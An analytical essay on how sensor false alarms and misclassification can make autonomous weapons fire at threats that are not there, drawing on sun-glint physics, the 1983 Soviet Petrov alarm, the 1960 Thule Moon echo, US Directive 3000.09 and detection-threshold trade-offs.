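# Sensor Failure and Misclassification in Autonomous Targeting, and the Risk of Counterattack on a False Alarm

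## How an automated weapon comes to fire at a threat that is not there

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. Navies have had automated guns against incoming missiles since about 1980, armies have similar guns around their bases, and some newer weapons search for targets over open ground. All of them act on reports from their sensors and software, which can be wrong. A false alarm is a report of a threat where there is none. A misclassification puts a real object in the wrong category, as when a friendly jet is labeled a missile. Either can lead to an unintended engagement, an attack on something the operators did not mean to attack. A rival state may shoot back if the attack hits something of its own.

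*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) gives the standard example, a severe political crisis in which both sides think war could break out and swarms of armed drones are deployed close to each other. At that distance, the control software has a split second to respond to signs of an attack by evading or striking back, and a side that waits may lose its drones before it has used them. An escalation could then start although nobody has attacked, because the software mistakes sun glint for a rocket flame, the other side moves suddenly, or a system malfunctions.

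Altmann and Sauer give this hypothetical example in a sentence or two of an article that argues for a treaty ban, and they name no sensor and estimate no probability. The example is still a good place to start because its three triggers involve different kinds of error. In the case of the glint, there is no rocket. In the case of the sudden move, a drone really does move, but the software misinterprets the movement. The malfunction can happen without any event outside the machine.

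Altmann and Sauer also argue that nobody could test or train for such encounters beforehand. That seems right for encounters between two rival programs, since neither side will share its code with the other, but it is much less convincing for glint, which an owner can study with its own sensors on any sunny day. They add that Cold War warning systems also produced false alarms, some of them from sunlight on clouds, as in the famous Soviet alarm of 1983, but a ballistic missile took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and people used that time to check.

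### From sensor to shot

The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy put into service in 1980, carries out every step from first detection to last shot in one mount. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes a cycle of search, detection, threat evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment, with no operator input while the cycle runs. Other designs divide the work differently, but seven steps cover most of it: detection, tracking, classification, identification, decision, engagement and assessment. Phalanx searches by radar, so sun glint is not its main source of false alarms. The example here is instead a hypothetical weapon whose infrared sensor looks for the plume, the hot exhaust of a rocket motor, and it traces the effect of one flash of sunlight at each step.

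At the detection stage, the software flags any point that becomes much brighter than its surroundings. It flags the flash correctly, because the light is real and the instrument has not failed.

The software joins successive detections into a track, its running record of one object's position and speed. A rule that requires several detections in a row rejects many glints, because a single flash does not make a track. Some glints still pass, because as the aircraft or ship carrying the sensor moves, a glint can slide across water or cloud and produce a line of detections.

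During classification, the software compares the track with stored descriptions of possible objects. Sari explains that the usual working assumption is that operators, not the weapon, define the target profile in advance, and the weapon looks for a match. A profile that amounts to "sudden, hot and bright" will match some glints.

*Identification.* The system next has to establish who the object belongs to. Friendly aircraft can answer a coded radio query through a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). Neither a patch of sunlight nor an enemy missile would reply, so the lack of a reply does not help the system tell them apart.

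*Decision.* A rule or a person determines whether the object is hostile, close enough and inside the permitted area. By this stage, a screen may show the flash as an inbound missile a few seconds from impact. Any doubt from the first step has been lost unless the designers made the system carry it forward.

*Engagement.* The weapon fires, either at the supposed missile or at the place the missile seemed to come from.

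After firing, the system assesses the result by checking whether the target is still there. If the target was only a glint that vanished when the angle of the light changed, the log may show a successful interception, and the error then counts as evidence that the weapon works.

Misclassifications and software faults can lead an automated weapon to fire at a nonexistent threat in the same way. The system might mistake a friendly jet returning to a ship for an enemy, or a program might mishandle good data.

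| Link | Friendly jet taken for a missile | Fault in the software |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The radar picks the jet up late and faintly, with little sign of its size | A recorded exercise plays into the live channel |
| Tracking | The software joins the jet's positions to another object's, and the record shows a dive nobody flew | A clock error puts the object somewhere it is not |
| Classification | Speed and heading fit the missile profile better than the aircraft profile | An update loads the wrong set of profiles |
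| Identification | The jet's coded reply does not arrive | The label "friend" attaches to the wrong track |
| Decision | The jet meets every condition of the firing rule | The program skips the check on the permitted area |
| Engagement | The interceptor hits a crewed aircraft | The order to abort never reaches the launcher |
| Assessment | The log records a missile destroyed | The track stays open and the weapon fires again |

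In both columns, as with the glint, the later steps can work exactly as designed and still make things worse. A firing rule applied correctly to a wrong track produces a wrong shot. An investigator therefore has to work backwards from the shot, and may find that the component that "failed" is several steps before it.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon, and as an unintended engagement

Most people who argue about autonomous weapons use the definitions in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, which took effect on 25 January 2023. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September 2026, so a newer text may have replaced the 2023 wording. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to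 Defense Secretary Hegseth that a rapid update could put US troops and allies at risk, and asked what would reduce that risk if the revision shortened testing or limited human judgement over the use of force.

The 2023 text defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage ...". Target selection means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but "tanks of this model" does not. International definitions are similar to the American one. Sari quotes 2026 formulations from the Red Cross and from the chair of the UN expert group on these weapons, and both are based on selecting and engaging targets without human intervention.

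The Department of Defense defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets". The definition includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

The burst fired at the glint is a failure, which the directive defines as an inability to perform as intended or designed. It is not clearly an unintended engagement, because it strikes no person or object. A counterattack on the other side's drones is harder to classify. The commander meant the weapon to hit those drones only if they attacked, and they had not, so the sensible reading is that the engagement was unintended. A lawyer could reply that the drones were in the target set all along. Writing the condition down before the weapon is deployed would help an accident board settle the question.

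The directive also allows some risk. It explains that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and that the goal is not a weapon that never fires. It gives no number for the acceptable level, so somebody has to choose one.

### In the loop and on the loop

An automated weapon with a human in the loop fires only if a person approves each attack. If the human is instead on the loop, they watch and can stop an attack, but the weapon fires if they do nothing.

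Just Security's analysis *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) roughly matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon directive's semi-autonomous class and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised autonomous weapons. The directive still counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous because they can select and engage targets without further input. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) adds "human out of the loop", another name for full autonomy.

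American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person must assess the setting and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. The Congressional Research Service (2026) points out that the policy does not require a human in the loop, though readers often think it does. In the glint example, an officer who examined the area that morning and switched on the automatic mode could have exercised the required judgement, even though no one looked at the flash.

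A weapon's label also does not determine how a crew uses it. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each engagement, according to Just Security. That is a human in the loop, by procedure and by system design. If the requirement for operator approval is largely a setting or a standing order, it can change much faster than the hardware, and a safety case written for one mode does not cover the other.

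### Weapons that already fire without a decision on each shot

Close-in defences are the oldest group. More than twenty countries besides the United States have adopted Phalanx. Similar systems, according to Sari, include the Dutch Goalkeeper and the German MANTIS, which defends against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Active protection systems, such as Israel's Trophy, defend armoured vehicles against anti-tank rockets, and some longer-range air-defence batteries, such as the American Patriot, have an automatic mode. These systems use automation because there is little time to respond. A missile flying at 300 metres a second and first seen six kilometres away arrives in twenty seconds, and the defence has to detect, track and hit it well before that.

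The Department of Defense normally requires three senior officials to approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks and that fire at equipment, not people. These weapons must still pass testing and legal review. There is a case for the exemption because such weapons have been in service for a long time, but it means that the weapons whose crews have the least time to catch a false alarm do not get the most senior review.

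Loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target to dive into, form a smaller group. From the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy could detect and destroy enemy radar transmitters, and according to Just Security, it arguably already met the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. A 2021 UN report described the use of the Turkish Kargu-2 in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts called that full autonomy, but the manufacturer rejects the description.

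The clearest new example from the past two years is Russia's V2U, a loitering munition deployed in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence calls it autonomous, and it can reportedly use AI to find, select and attack targets with no operator involved. Ukraine has wreckage to examine, but as the country under attack it also has an interest in how the weapon is portrayed. The capability is plausible, but how often Russia uses it remains unclear. Ukraine's own Operation Spiderweb, a June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, was slightly less autonomous. Just Security recounts that operators picked the final target groups on their screens, while the drones could keep flying after losing the radio link, prioritise targets by onboard vision and detonate by themselves.

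Contrary to a common belief, US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Just Security interprets the directive as authorising no offensive, fully autonomous system at present. It knows of no report to the contrary, but also of no official statement that none is deployed. The number of autonomous weapons seems most likely to grow in defences against drones. In *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, Vincent (2026) reports on a November memo meant to reform the Pentagon's slow approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. Buying them faster means more sensors watching for small, fast objects among birds and civil aircraft, and more pressure to let the weapons fire automatically, though it does not by itself mean that they will.

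CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, also from 2026, goes further and proposes treating the software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. This is useful for understanding false alarms because the drone that fires may be working perfectly but acting on an error from a sensor miles away.

### Structured and open settings

Automatic guns have been at sea for more than forty years, but Altmann and Sauer worry about weapons that would operate in less controlled conditions. The older defences are stationary or mounted on ships and trailers. They fire at inanimate objects and repeat pre-programmed actions within tight limits, in fairly structured and controlled surroundings. The weapons that worry Altmann and Sauer would operate in "dynamic, unstructured, open environments" for long periods after activation, against buildings, individuals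 or vehicles with people inside. They might also change their behaviour by learning.

The designers of an automatic ship's gun can write a short list that covers most of what will approach the ship fast and low. The crew can also switch off the automatic mode when friendly aircraft are due. A weapon that searches a valley for armoured vehicles will also encounter tractors, wrecks, buses and its own side's trucks, in any light. Its designers cannot list everything it will encounter, so they have to hope it handles the rest correctly.

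Delay can widen the gap between the target a commander chose and what the weapon attacks. Just Security gives the example of a swarm sent against a particular tank formation that reconnaissance saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover, and it is unclear whether hunting them one by one still carries out the commander's choice. The same difficulty arises in law. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and the Red Cross suggests that operators must complete this verification before launch. Sari argues that they cannot do so when they have chosen only a category of target, because the duty applies to the actual object attacked and nobody knows at launch which object that will be.

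Altmann and Sauer admit that the line between the two kinds of weapon is blurred, and wrote in 2017 that autonomous weapons in their sense were not yet operational. By the Pentagon's broader definition, some had been in service for decades. The definition matters less here than a case they place in the grey area, the defensive system that automatically targets the source of incoming fire. A gun that shoots at a phantom missile usually just wastes ammunition, though the falling rounds can do harm. A system that returns fire on a phantom launch hits a real launcher and crew that did not fire. Even in a well-ordered defensive position with every parameter tightly set, such a system is still the kind of weapon described in the sun-glint example.

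### The questions for an assessor

The order matters, because each answer limits what the next one can be.

1. In the mode its crew will really use, what may the weapon fire at, where and for how long, and what happens if nobody touches the controls?
2. What in that place can look like an attack to its sensors, and would the same thing fool all of them at once?
3. Real attacks being rare, how many of its alarms will be false?
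4. How well does it classify objects in light, weather and clutter unlike its training data, and does it hold fire when the evidence is weak?
5. Which faults in the software, the IFF system or the data links could send a wrong track down the chain?
6. What can the person assigned to check it learn, in the seconds available, from anything other than the machine's own output?
7. If it fires in error, what does the shot hit, and how will the other side's people and weapons respond?
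8. Given all that, which actions may it take without a person's approval, and who has the authority to change the answer?

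## Find out what can look like an attack: sunlight, cloud and the 1983 Soviet false alarm

An optical missile-warning sensor measures only light. Each pixel records how much light arrives from one direction within a chosen band of wavelengths. Software compares each reading with those of the surrounding pixels and with the same pixel's reading a moment earlier to get five clues: brightness, colour, size in the image, flicker and motion. Sunlight reflected off water or cloud can match a rocket plume on several of these clues. Which ones match depends on the sensor and its location.

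### How a glint matches a plume

Every sensor starts by measuring brightness, which is a poor clue to a missile launch. A missile's plume is bright because burnt propellant is very hot, but the sun is hotter, and a mirror-like surface reflects a dimmed image of the sun into the sensor.

Colour is a better way to distinguish a rocket plume from sunlight. Burning rocket fuel produces mostly water vapour and carbon dioxide. Forden, Podvig and Postol explain in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) that these hot gases radiate most strongly in narrow bands near 2.7 and 4.3 micrometres, several times the wavelength of visible light. Reflected sunlight has no such peaks but includes some light at nearly every infrared wavelength. A sensor that records only one band therefore cannot show whether the light belongs to a peak or to a smooth spread.

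Size in the image rarely helps to tell a flame from a glint of sunlight, because at useful distances both are smaller than a pixel. On the Defense Support Program satellites, which the United States began launching around 1970 to detect missiles, one pixel covers about a square kilometre of ground. Each pixel of a drone's sensor might cover five metres at a distance of five kilometres, and the flame of a small rocket fits inside that. Flicker doesn't help much either, because turbulence makes a flame flicker and waves make a glint flicker.

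Motion is the clue designers trust most. It works well from orbit, where a climbing missile crosses the background while most natural bright spots stay put. It is less useful to an aircraft under attack, because a missile on a collision course stays at the same bearing and only gets brighter. A glint on calm water also stays at the same bearing if the aircraft is flying straight and level, because the direction of the reflection depends only on the direction of the sun. The software then has to distinguish them by how the brightness grows.

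### Diffuse and mirror-like reflection

Soil, snow and most clouds reflect sunlight diffusely, scattering it in every direction so that any one observer receives a little. Calm water, ice, glass and metal can produce specular reflection, in which light leaves at the same angle at which it arrived, as it does from a mirror. Some high clouds also reflect sunlight this way when the flat ice crystals in them float level.

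A perfect mirror reflecting the sun looks about 46,000 times brighter than a perfectly white matt surface in the same sunlight, because the sun fills so little of the sky. Water viewed from above reflects only about 2 per cent of the light, but a glint that fills a sensor pixel is still about 900 times brighter than the white surface. At low angles, water reflects much more.

The same concentration makes glints rare. The sun is half a degree wide, so a flat surface reflects it into a beam half a degree wide, and no one outside that beam sees the glint. The sun also moves a quarter of a degree a minute, so a fixed camera records a flash from a fixed window for about two minutes. An aircraft flying at 200 metres a second, two kilometres from the window, crosses the beam in about a tenth of a second. Waves and uneven cloud make these figures less exact because their small facets tilt in different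 directions, so more observers see a weaker, longer glint.

A design team will therefore learn a lot about diffuse reflection from a few weeks of trials, and perhaps nothing about mirror-like reflection. However, anyone who knows where the sun, the surface and the sensor are can calculate when a glint is possible.

### What each remedy costs

A sensor can avoid sunlight by using a band where there is none. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light at wavelengths shorter than about 0.28 micrometres, so near the ground a plume stands out against an almost black background. The sun practically cannot cause false alarms in this band, though arc welding and some lamps still can.

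The drawback of ultraviolet sensors is their short range. *Two-color infrared missile warning sensors* (2005) reports that those on aircraft detected older shoulder-fired missiles, which have bright flames, at 3 to 5 kilometres, roughly the distance from which such missiles are a threat. The sensors detected missiles with newer propellants later because their plumes are dimmer. A missile that averages 500 metres a second covers four kilometres in eight seconds, and in that time the crew or the software has to check the alarm and act on it.

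Infrared sensors detect the same missile much further away, and detection at ten kilometres would give 20 seconds of warning. But they have to distinguish the missile's plume from sunlit cloud, water, warm ground and fires, and by 2005 the resulting false alarms had kept them out of aircraft warning systems. Air forces have since fielded infrared sensors, including models that compare two wavelength bands.

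Satellite designers found that they could filter out most reflected sunlight by using infrared wavelengths that the atmosphere absorbs. The atmosphere contains the same two gases as a rocket's exhaust, and when cold they absorb light at the wavelengths they emit when hot. Sunlight reflected from low cloud or the sea crosses the lower air twice and loses most of its light in those bands, so the ground looks dark and a plume above the thick air looks bright. A plume still inside the thick air is invisible. Forden and colleagues calculate that, for a satellite with a low-angle view, a missile appears at 2.7 micrometres only once it has climbed to 10 or 15 kilometres, and at 4.3 micrometres only at 30 to 40. The satellite therefore misses about the first minute of a flight of 25 to 30 minutes, which seems a good trade for a darker background. A drone watching for short-range rockets cannot make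 the same trade, because those rockets spend their whole flight in the lower air.

A sensor can also distinguish a plume from a glint by measuring light in the plume's band and in a neighbouring "guard" band where the plume is weak, then comparing the ratio of the two. Suppose a plume gives readings of 100 and 10, and a glint gives 100 and 120. A single-band sensor would record 100 for both, but the second reading separates them. But a very bright glint can push both channels to their maximum, which makes the ratio meaningless. Air also absorbs a distant plume's light at the same wavelengths that make it distinctive. And if the two cameras take their pictures at slightly different moments, a flickering glint can produce almost any ratio.

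The US Air Force Research Laboratory built a test system that dealt with the timing problem. *Clutter and signatures from near infrared testbed sensor* (Sanderson, McCalmont and colleagues, 2008) describes two 1004 by 1004 pixel cameras, each with its own filter, and a recorder that could store up to 48 full frames a second so that the two bands matched in time. The team recorded backgrounds from the ground and in flight, and measured individual threats and known causes of false alarms. They worked in the near infrared, where ordinary commercial silicon detectors work but sunlight is strong, and they called rejecting sun-induced false alarms a critical issue. Their measurements showed a useful ability to tell threats from false alarms. An assessor needs that ability expressed as a number, such as false alarms per flight hour over a named kind of terrain at a stated sun angle.

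*Two-color infrared missile warning sensors* instead calculated which pair of mid-infrared bands would give the longest detection range across many propellants. Testing that prediction requires flight recordings like the Air Force's.

The telescope on a Defense Support Program satellite sweeps a line of about 6,000 pixels around the image of the Earth every ten seconds. Software on board removes the part of the scene that changes slowly from place to place, then sends every point above a set brightness to the ground, real or false. These points make up about half a per cent of what the detector collects. Tracking then compares each point with the scans ten seconds before and after. Between scans, a real missile has usually moved into another one-kilometre square, while most natural false signals have hardly moved.

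A ten-second wait matters little when a missile's flight lasts half an hour, but for an aircraft with eight seconds of warning, even a two-second wait uses up a quarter of the time. A rule that requires a steady flame can also lose track of a real rocket, because the plume goes out between stages.

Polarising filters are another option. They would cut glare much as sunglasses do, but they would also block about half the light from an ordinary plume. In 2000, Forden and colleagues were surprised that nobody had yet tried them in an early-warning satellite.

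### The alarm of 26 September 1983

The Soviet Oko ("eye") satellites used two of these remedies together. From about 32,000 kilometres above northern Europe, each viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, at the very edge of the Earth's disc. A rising missile would soon appear against black space, while sunlight reflected from the ground below it would pass through a very long stretch of absorbing air. The satellites depended on this view because their sensors could detect a burning motor against space but not against the Earth's surface, according to *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002).

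The system was also new and unreliable. It began limited operation in 1978 and went on combat duty in 1982, and only seven of the first 13 satellites worked for more than 100 days.

Shortly after midnight in Moscow, while it was still daylight in Montana, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was near the top of its orbit. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding the shift at Serpukhov-15, the ground station south of Moscow that received the satellites' data. The computer reported the launch of an American missile, then four more. Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) that the later detections raised the message to "missile attack" and that the alarm apparently went up the whole chain of command automatically.

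Forden and colleagues reconstructed the probable cause from the geometry. A straight line from Cosmos 1382 through Malmstrom Air Force Base, the main missile field in Montana, would have continued to the sun at that moment. Any scattered high clouds over the base would have been above most of the air that absorbs sunlight. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, clouds and satellite could line up so that the clouds acted like mirrors and reflected a great deal of sunlight into the sensor, even though the designers had chosen its viewing angle to keep sunlight out. The computer would have counted another launch as each cloud caught the light.

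The three authors call the cloud explanation a guess, and they cite no weather observation from Montana. The evidence that sunlight caused the alarm is stronger. Podvig's 2002 history attributes it to software that could not properly handle reflections of the sun. A high-level commission reportedly found that the software had misprocessed the signal in difficult lighting. That account comes from the recollections of Yuri Votintsev, a retired general who had commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces. He was well placed to know, but he was also describing his own service. Sunlight was very probably the cause, and mirror-like high cloud over Malmstrom is a good but unproven explanation of how.

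Forden suggests in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that this may have been the first such alignment since the system became operational. The Soviet military had formally accepted the system in December 1982, nine months earlier. A trial shorter than a year can easily miss an alignment that depends on the season.

### What Petrov could check

The crew first tested the equipment and the software and found no malfunction. This was only weak evidence that the attack was real, because the detector had correctly recorded real light and the program had misclassified it as a missile launch.

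The operators also had a direct picture from the satellite's sensors, and they saw no launch in it. According to Podvig, Petrov reported the alarm as false after this visual check failed to confirm it. It is less certain how much weight he gave the check. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical Russian account, points out that Petrov said in some interviews that the lack of visual confirmation helped him decide, and in others that he was not allowed to use what the monitor operators told him.

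Popular accounts often mention that radar did not confirm the launches. This could reassure a general later that night, but it should not have reassured Petrov much. Soviet ground radars could detect a warhead only after it rose above their horizon, so they gave at most about 15 minutes' warning, against perhaps 30 with the satellites. Even in a real attack, the radar screens would have been empty for roughly the first 15 minutes. Petrov told the Russian news agency TASS that he called his superiors after two minutes.

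He had other reasons that did not depend on the sensor's data. He did not expect an American attack without warning, even in a tense year. He had learned to expect a massive strike, and he thought nobody would start a war with five missiles. He knew that the system was new and that false alarms happened.

These reasons were sensible and led to the right answer, but the argument from the number of launches succeeded partly by luck, because the count would have depended on how many clouds caught the sun. Forden suggests that the Soviet Union might have fired by mistake if the glint had looked like hundreds of launches. An assessor should be wary of any safeguard that works only when the false signal is small.

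Investigators later looked into Petrov's conduct, and he believed they wanted a scapegoat for flaws in a system that had gone into service too early. According to some accounts he was court-martialled, but Forden and colleagues mention only an investigation.

The Soviet Union then added a second angle of view. Podvig's launch table lists an early-warning satellite launched on 29 March 1984 into geostationary orbit, where it would stay above one point on the equator. Its position over the Atlantic let it view the same missile fields from a very different direction. A reflection strong enough to cause a false alarm on one satellite would miss the other, so at least one view would always be free of glint. A second sensor beside the first would have helped much less, because the same beam of sunlight would have reached both. Engineers also changed the hardware and software to filter out such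 reflections.

### How close it came to war

*The Man Who Saved the World*, a page by NTI, an American group that works on nuclear risks, gives the popular version of the story. In it, Petrov felt that something was wrong, paused despite protocol and pressure, and may have saved the world from all-out nuclear war.

Podvig (2025) agrees that Petrov made the correct call but disputes what would have happened if he had made the wrong one. In peacetime, Soviet missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The leadership first had to send a "preliminary command" to open the channels that would carry the order. An alarm from Serpukhov-15 went to the command post of the early-warning army, then to the Air Defence Forces, then to the General Staff. If the alarm still looked real, the duty officer there would set up a conference call with the political and military leaders, who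 could agree to send the preliminary command. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Only then could the leaders order a launch, and they could still decide against it.

On this account, if Petrov had confirmed the alarm and everyone above him had believed it, the most serious result would have been the preliminary command. Podvig finds no evidence that the General Staff considered even that, and thinks somebody would probably have recognised the error anyway. He calls the danger "somewhat exaggerated". In 2000 he and his co-authors had called the incident "all but disastrous", though they admitted that they did not know how launch authority was arranged.

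The Soviet leaders had reasons to wait. Their radars could not detect missiles early enough to leave much time for a decision, so launching on warning alone would have been extremely risky. They also expected to have enough weapons left after a first strike to retaliate. Podvig cites a Soviet document in which planners assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

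An earlier mistake supports his case. On 13 January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East showed off the system to a visiting party official by running the combat computer in training mode, and did not tell his superiors. A simulated missile attack from China appeared at every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. Nobody had started the retaliation procedure.

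Podvig writes, however, that documentary evidence on Soviet accidents is virtually nonexistent and that most of what is known comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. The system also made launch on warning technically possible, even if the leaders did not plan to rely on it. The preliminary command authorised a reserve command post to order a launch by itself if it both confirmed nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. A false alarm could not have met those conditions, but in a crisis it could have prompted the preliminary command and so removed one of the barriers to a launch.

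PIR Center goes further than Podvig and quotes a retired general, Vasily Lata, who says the satellites were still in trial operation and outside the control loop. That is hard to reconcile with their formal acceptance in 1982 and with an alarm that seems to have reached the General Staff. Lata's claim that a duty officer at Serpukhov-15 had no authority over missiles is more credible.

Podvig's version is more convincing. Petrov helped to stop an error early, without knowing what the people above him would do, and several later steps would very likely have stopped it too. The most important was the wait for explosions, which was possible because the leaders did not have to use their missiles at once or lose them. The drone swarm that Altmann and Sauer describe would have to be used at once or lost, so its software might act on a first report that the Soviet General Staff would have held for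 half an hour.

Russia may rely less on waiting today. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine allows nuclear use if there is reliable data of a ballistic missile attack, and the 2024 version adds a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks the actual procedure may not have changed much, since the reasons for the old one still hold. He also thinks a real move to launch on warning would make false alarms more dangerous.

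### A bright cloud in 2006 and a moonrise in 1960

American satellites can record the same kind of reflection. Forden gives an example in Arms Control Wonk's *SBIRS* (2008), named after the newer US warning satellites. In November 2006, one of these satellites recorded the launch of a Delta IV rocket from California. The sun, the Earth and the satellite were almost lined up, so the clouds near the Earth's edge looked considerably brighter than in a similar picture taken at local noon in June 2008. The 2006 picture exaggerates the effect because it adds up several hundred seconds of exposures, which brightens the still clouds and blurs the moving rocket.

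There was no false alarm, but Forden speculates that one would have been possible if a storm front had moved across the Earth's edge and the sun had lit its thunderheads one after another, so that they looked like a moving object. Taking images more often makes such a coincidence less likely, because the false "missile" has to follow a believable path through more points. He still prefers to rely on a second satellite.

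Radar avoids the problem of sunlight but has its own false signals. On 5 October 1960, only days after reaching initial operation, the US warning radar at Thule in Greenland picked up the rising Moon. A radar works out distance from the time an echo takes to return. An echo from a missile at the edge of Thule's range, about 4,600 kilometres away, takes three hundredths of a second. The Moon's echo took 2.6 seconds, and by then the radar had sent out many more pulses. A receiver that matches an echo to the latest pulse will place the object far too close.

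Accounts of the reaction differ. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) repeats the well-known claim that the system reported a massive attack with 99.9 per cent certainty, and notes that some sources describe calm checking and others near panic. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes bombers poised on runways and echoes that looked exactly like missiles. But *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues), a formerly secret study for the Pentagon, states that the system predicted no impact points and that the air-defence and bomber commands both treated the alarm as false.

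*BMEWS* (McManus, 1996), a memoir by a radar technician at Thule, is closer to the official version than Time's account is. McManus writes that the speeds and angles did not match a real threat, and that the number of echoes overwhelmed the computer. He worked on the tracking radar, which Thule did not have until 1961, so he probably heard the story from others.

*History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Force history by Ray, records that the 1957 requirement required the designers to reject signals from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. Ray's summary of it does not mention the Moon. The tracking radar, which was meant to reduce false alarms, was also missing. A budget limit had delayed it, and construction at Thule began only that October.

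Engineers then added a device called "Moon Gater", which changed the receiver's frequency every second and a half. A missile's echo would usually return before the next change, but the Moon's would return after it, when the receiver was tuned to a different frequency. The device put the receivers slightly out of tune, so the crew switched it on only when the Moon was forecast to rise in the radar's field of view.

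### A list for one sensor, one place and one season

The Moon Gater worked because somebody knew the cause of the false signal and could look up when it would return. An assessor can do the same for sunlight, for example with an infrared warning sensor on a 30-metre mast on a west-facing coast at 50 degrees north. On calm water, the glint lies in the same compass direction as the sun, and as far below the horizontal as the sun is above it. The glint is 170 metres from the mast when the sun is 10 degrees up, and 1.7 kilometres away when the sun is 1 degree up. As the sun sets, the glint keeps moving towards the horizon, where a low-flying missile would first appear.

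At this latitude, the bearing of sunset shifts by about 76 degrees between midwinter and midsummer, so a trial in June tests the sensor against a different stretch of sea from a trial in December. The list below is for the same hypothetical sensor in late September, around the equinox, when the sun sets roughly due west.

| Possible false signal | When and where | How to tell it from a missile |
|---|---|---|
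| Sun on the sea | Due west, in the hour before sunset | It keeps the sun's bearing, and two bands show no plume peak |
| Bright edges of broken cloud | Near the sun, on windy afternoons | They drift slowly with the wind |
| Windows across the bay | Fixed bearings, for minutes at a time on sunny mornings | They flash from the same places on the next clear day |
| Ferry and aircraft exhaust | Regular routes and times | Colour may not help, since the gas is hot; speed and timetable do |
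| Stubble fires | Farmland to either side, after harvest | Colour may not help here either, but fires stay where they are |
| A friendly rocket at a practice range | Dates in the range calendar | The plume is real, so the crew needs advance notice |

The assessor can draft a list of things that look like an attack from calculation and local knowledge. Farmers, pilots and harbour staff will know things that no sensor engineer would think of. The assessor then needs recordings, ideally from a full year and at least from the season in which the weapon will operate. These should include the points that the tracking software rejected as well as the alarms, because a signal that narrowly failed the test in a calm sea may pass it in a rough one. The recordings also have to be raw, so that a team can run every old false signal through each new version of the software. Older American satellites discarded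 nearly all their background data on board, while the Soviet ones sent essentially everything to the ground, which gave Soviet engineers a detailed record of how natural backgrounds behave that they could use to improve the filters.

Each entry should name every other sensor that the same cause could mislead. Sunset glint, for example, can mislead two infrared cameras on the same mast, but not a radar. Each entry should also record which real attacks the filter for that cause could miss. If the software ignores a strip of sea around the sun's bearing before dusk, it prevents the false alarms but also gives no warning of a real missile from that direction.

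Some alarms will have no known cause. Each needs its own row with the date, the sun's position, the weather and the software version. Until somebody explains an alarm, the team should count it as a false signal that can recur.

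## Work out how many alarms will be false

To judge whether an alarm is likely to be real, an assessor needs to know how often real attacks come, how many of them the sensor detects, and how often something harmless, such as the evening sun, sets it off. Even if a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks, nine in ten of its alarms may be false.

### One threshold, two errors

Warning software typically scores each event for its resemblance to an attack and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The scores of missiles and harmless events overlap, since a distant plume in haze may score lower than a bright glint. A designer who raises the threshold to exclude the glint then loses the plume as well. These invented figures show the trade-off for one sensor:

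| Threshold | Missiles detected | Harmless events that set off an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 80% | 0.1% |
| 70 | 95% | 1% |
| 50 | 99% | 5% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 20% |

Engineers plot the share of missiles detected against the share of harmless events that set off an alarm, which gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve climbs steeply at first and then flattens. Changing the threshold only moves the sensor along its curve. Better information, such as a second wavelength band, can lift the whole curve, so that missed missiles and false alarms both become rarer.

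Unless the sensors change, making missed attacks less likely makes false alarms more likely. Marsh (1985) describes this trade-off in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, but omits the condition about sensors. Marsh also calls a missed attack a Type I error and a false alarm a Type II error, the reverse of the usual labels, so a safety case is clearer if it avoids both terms.

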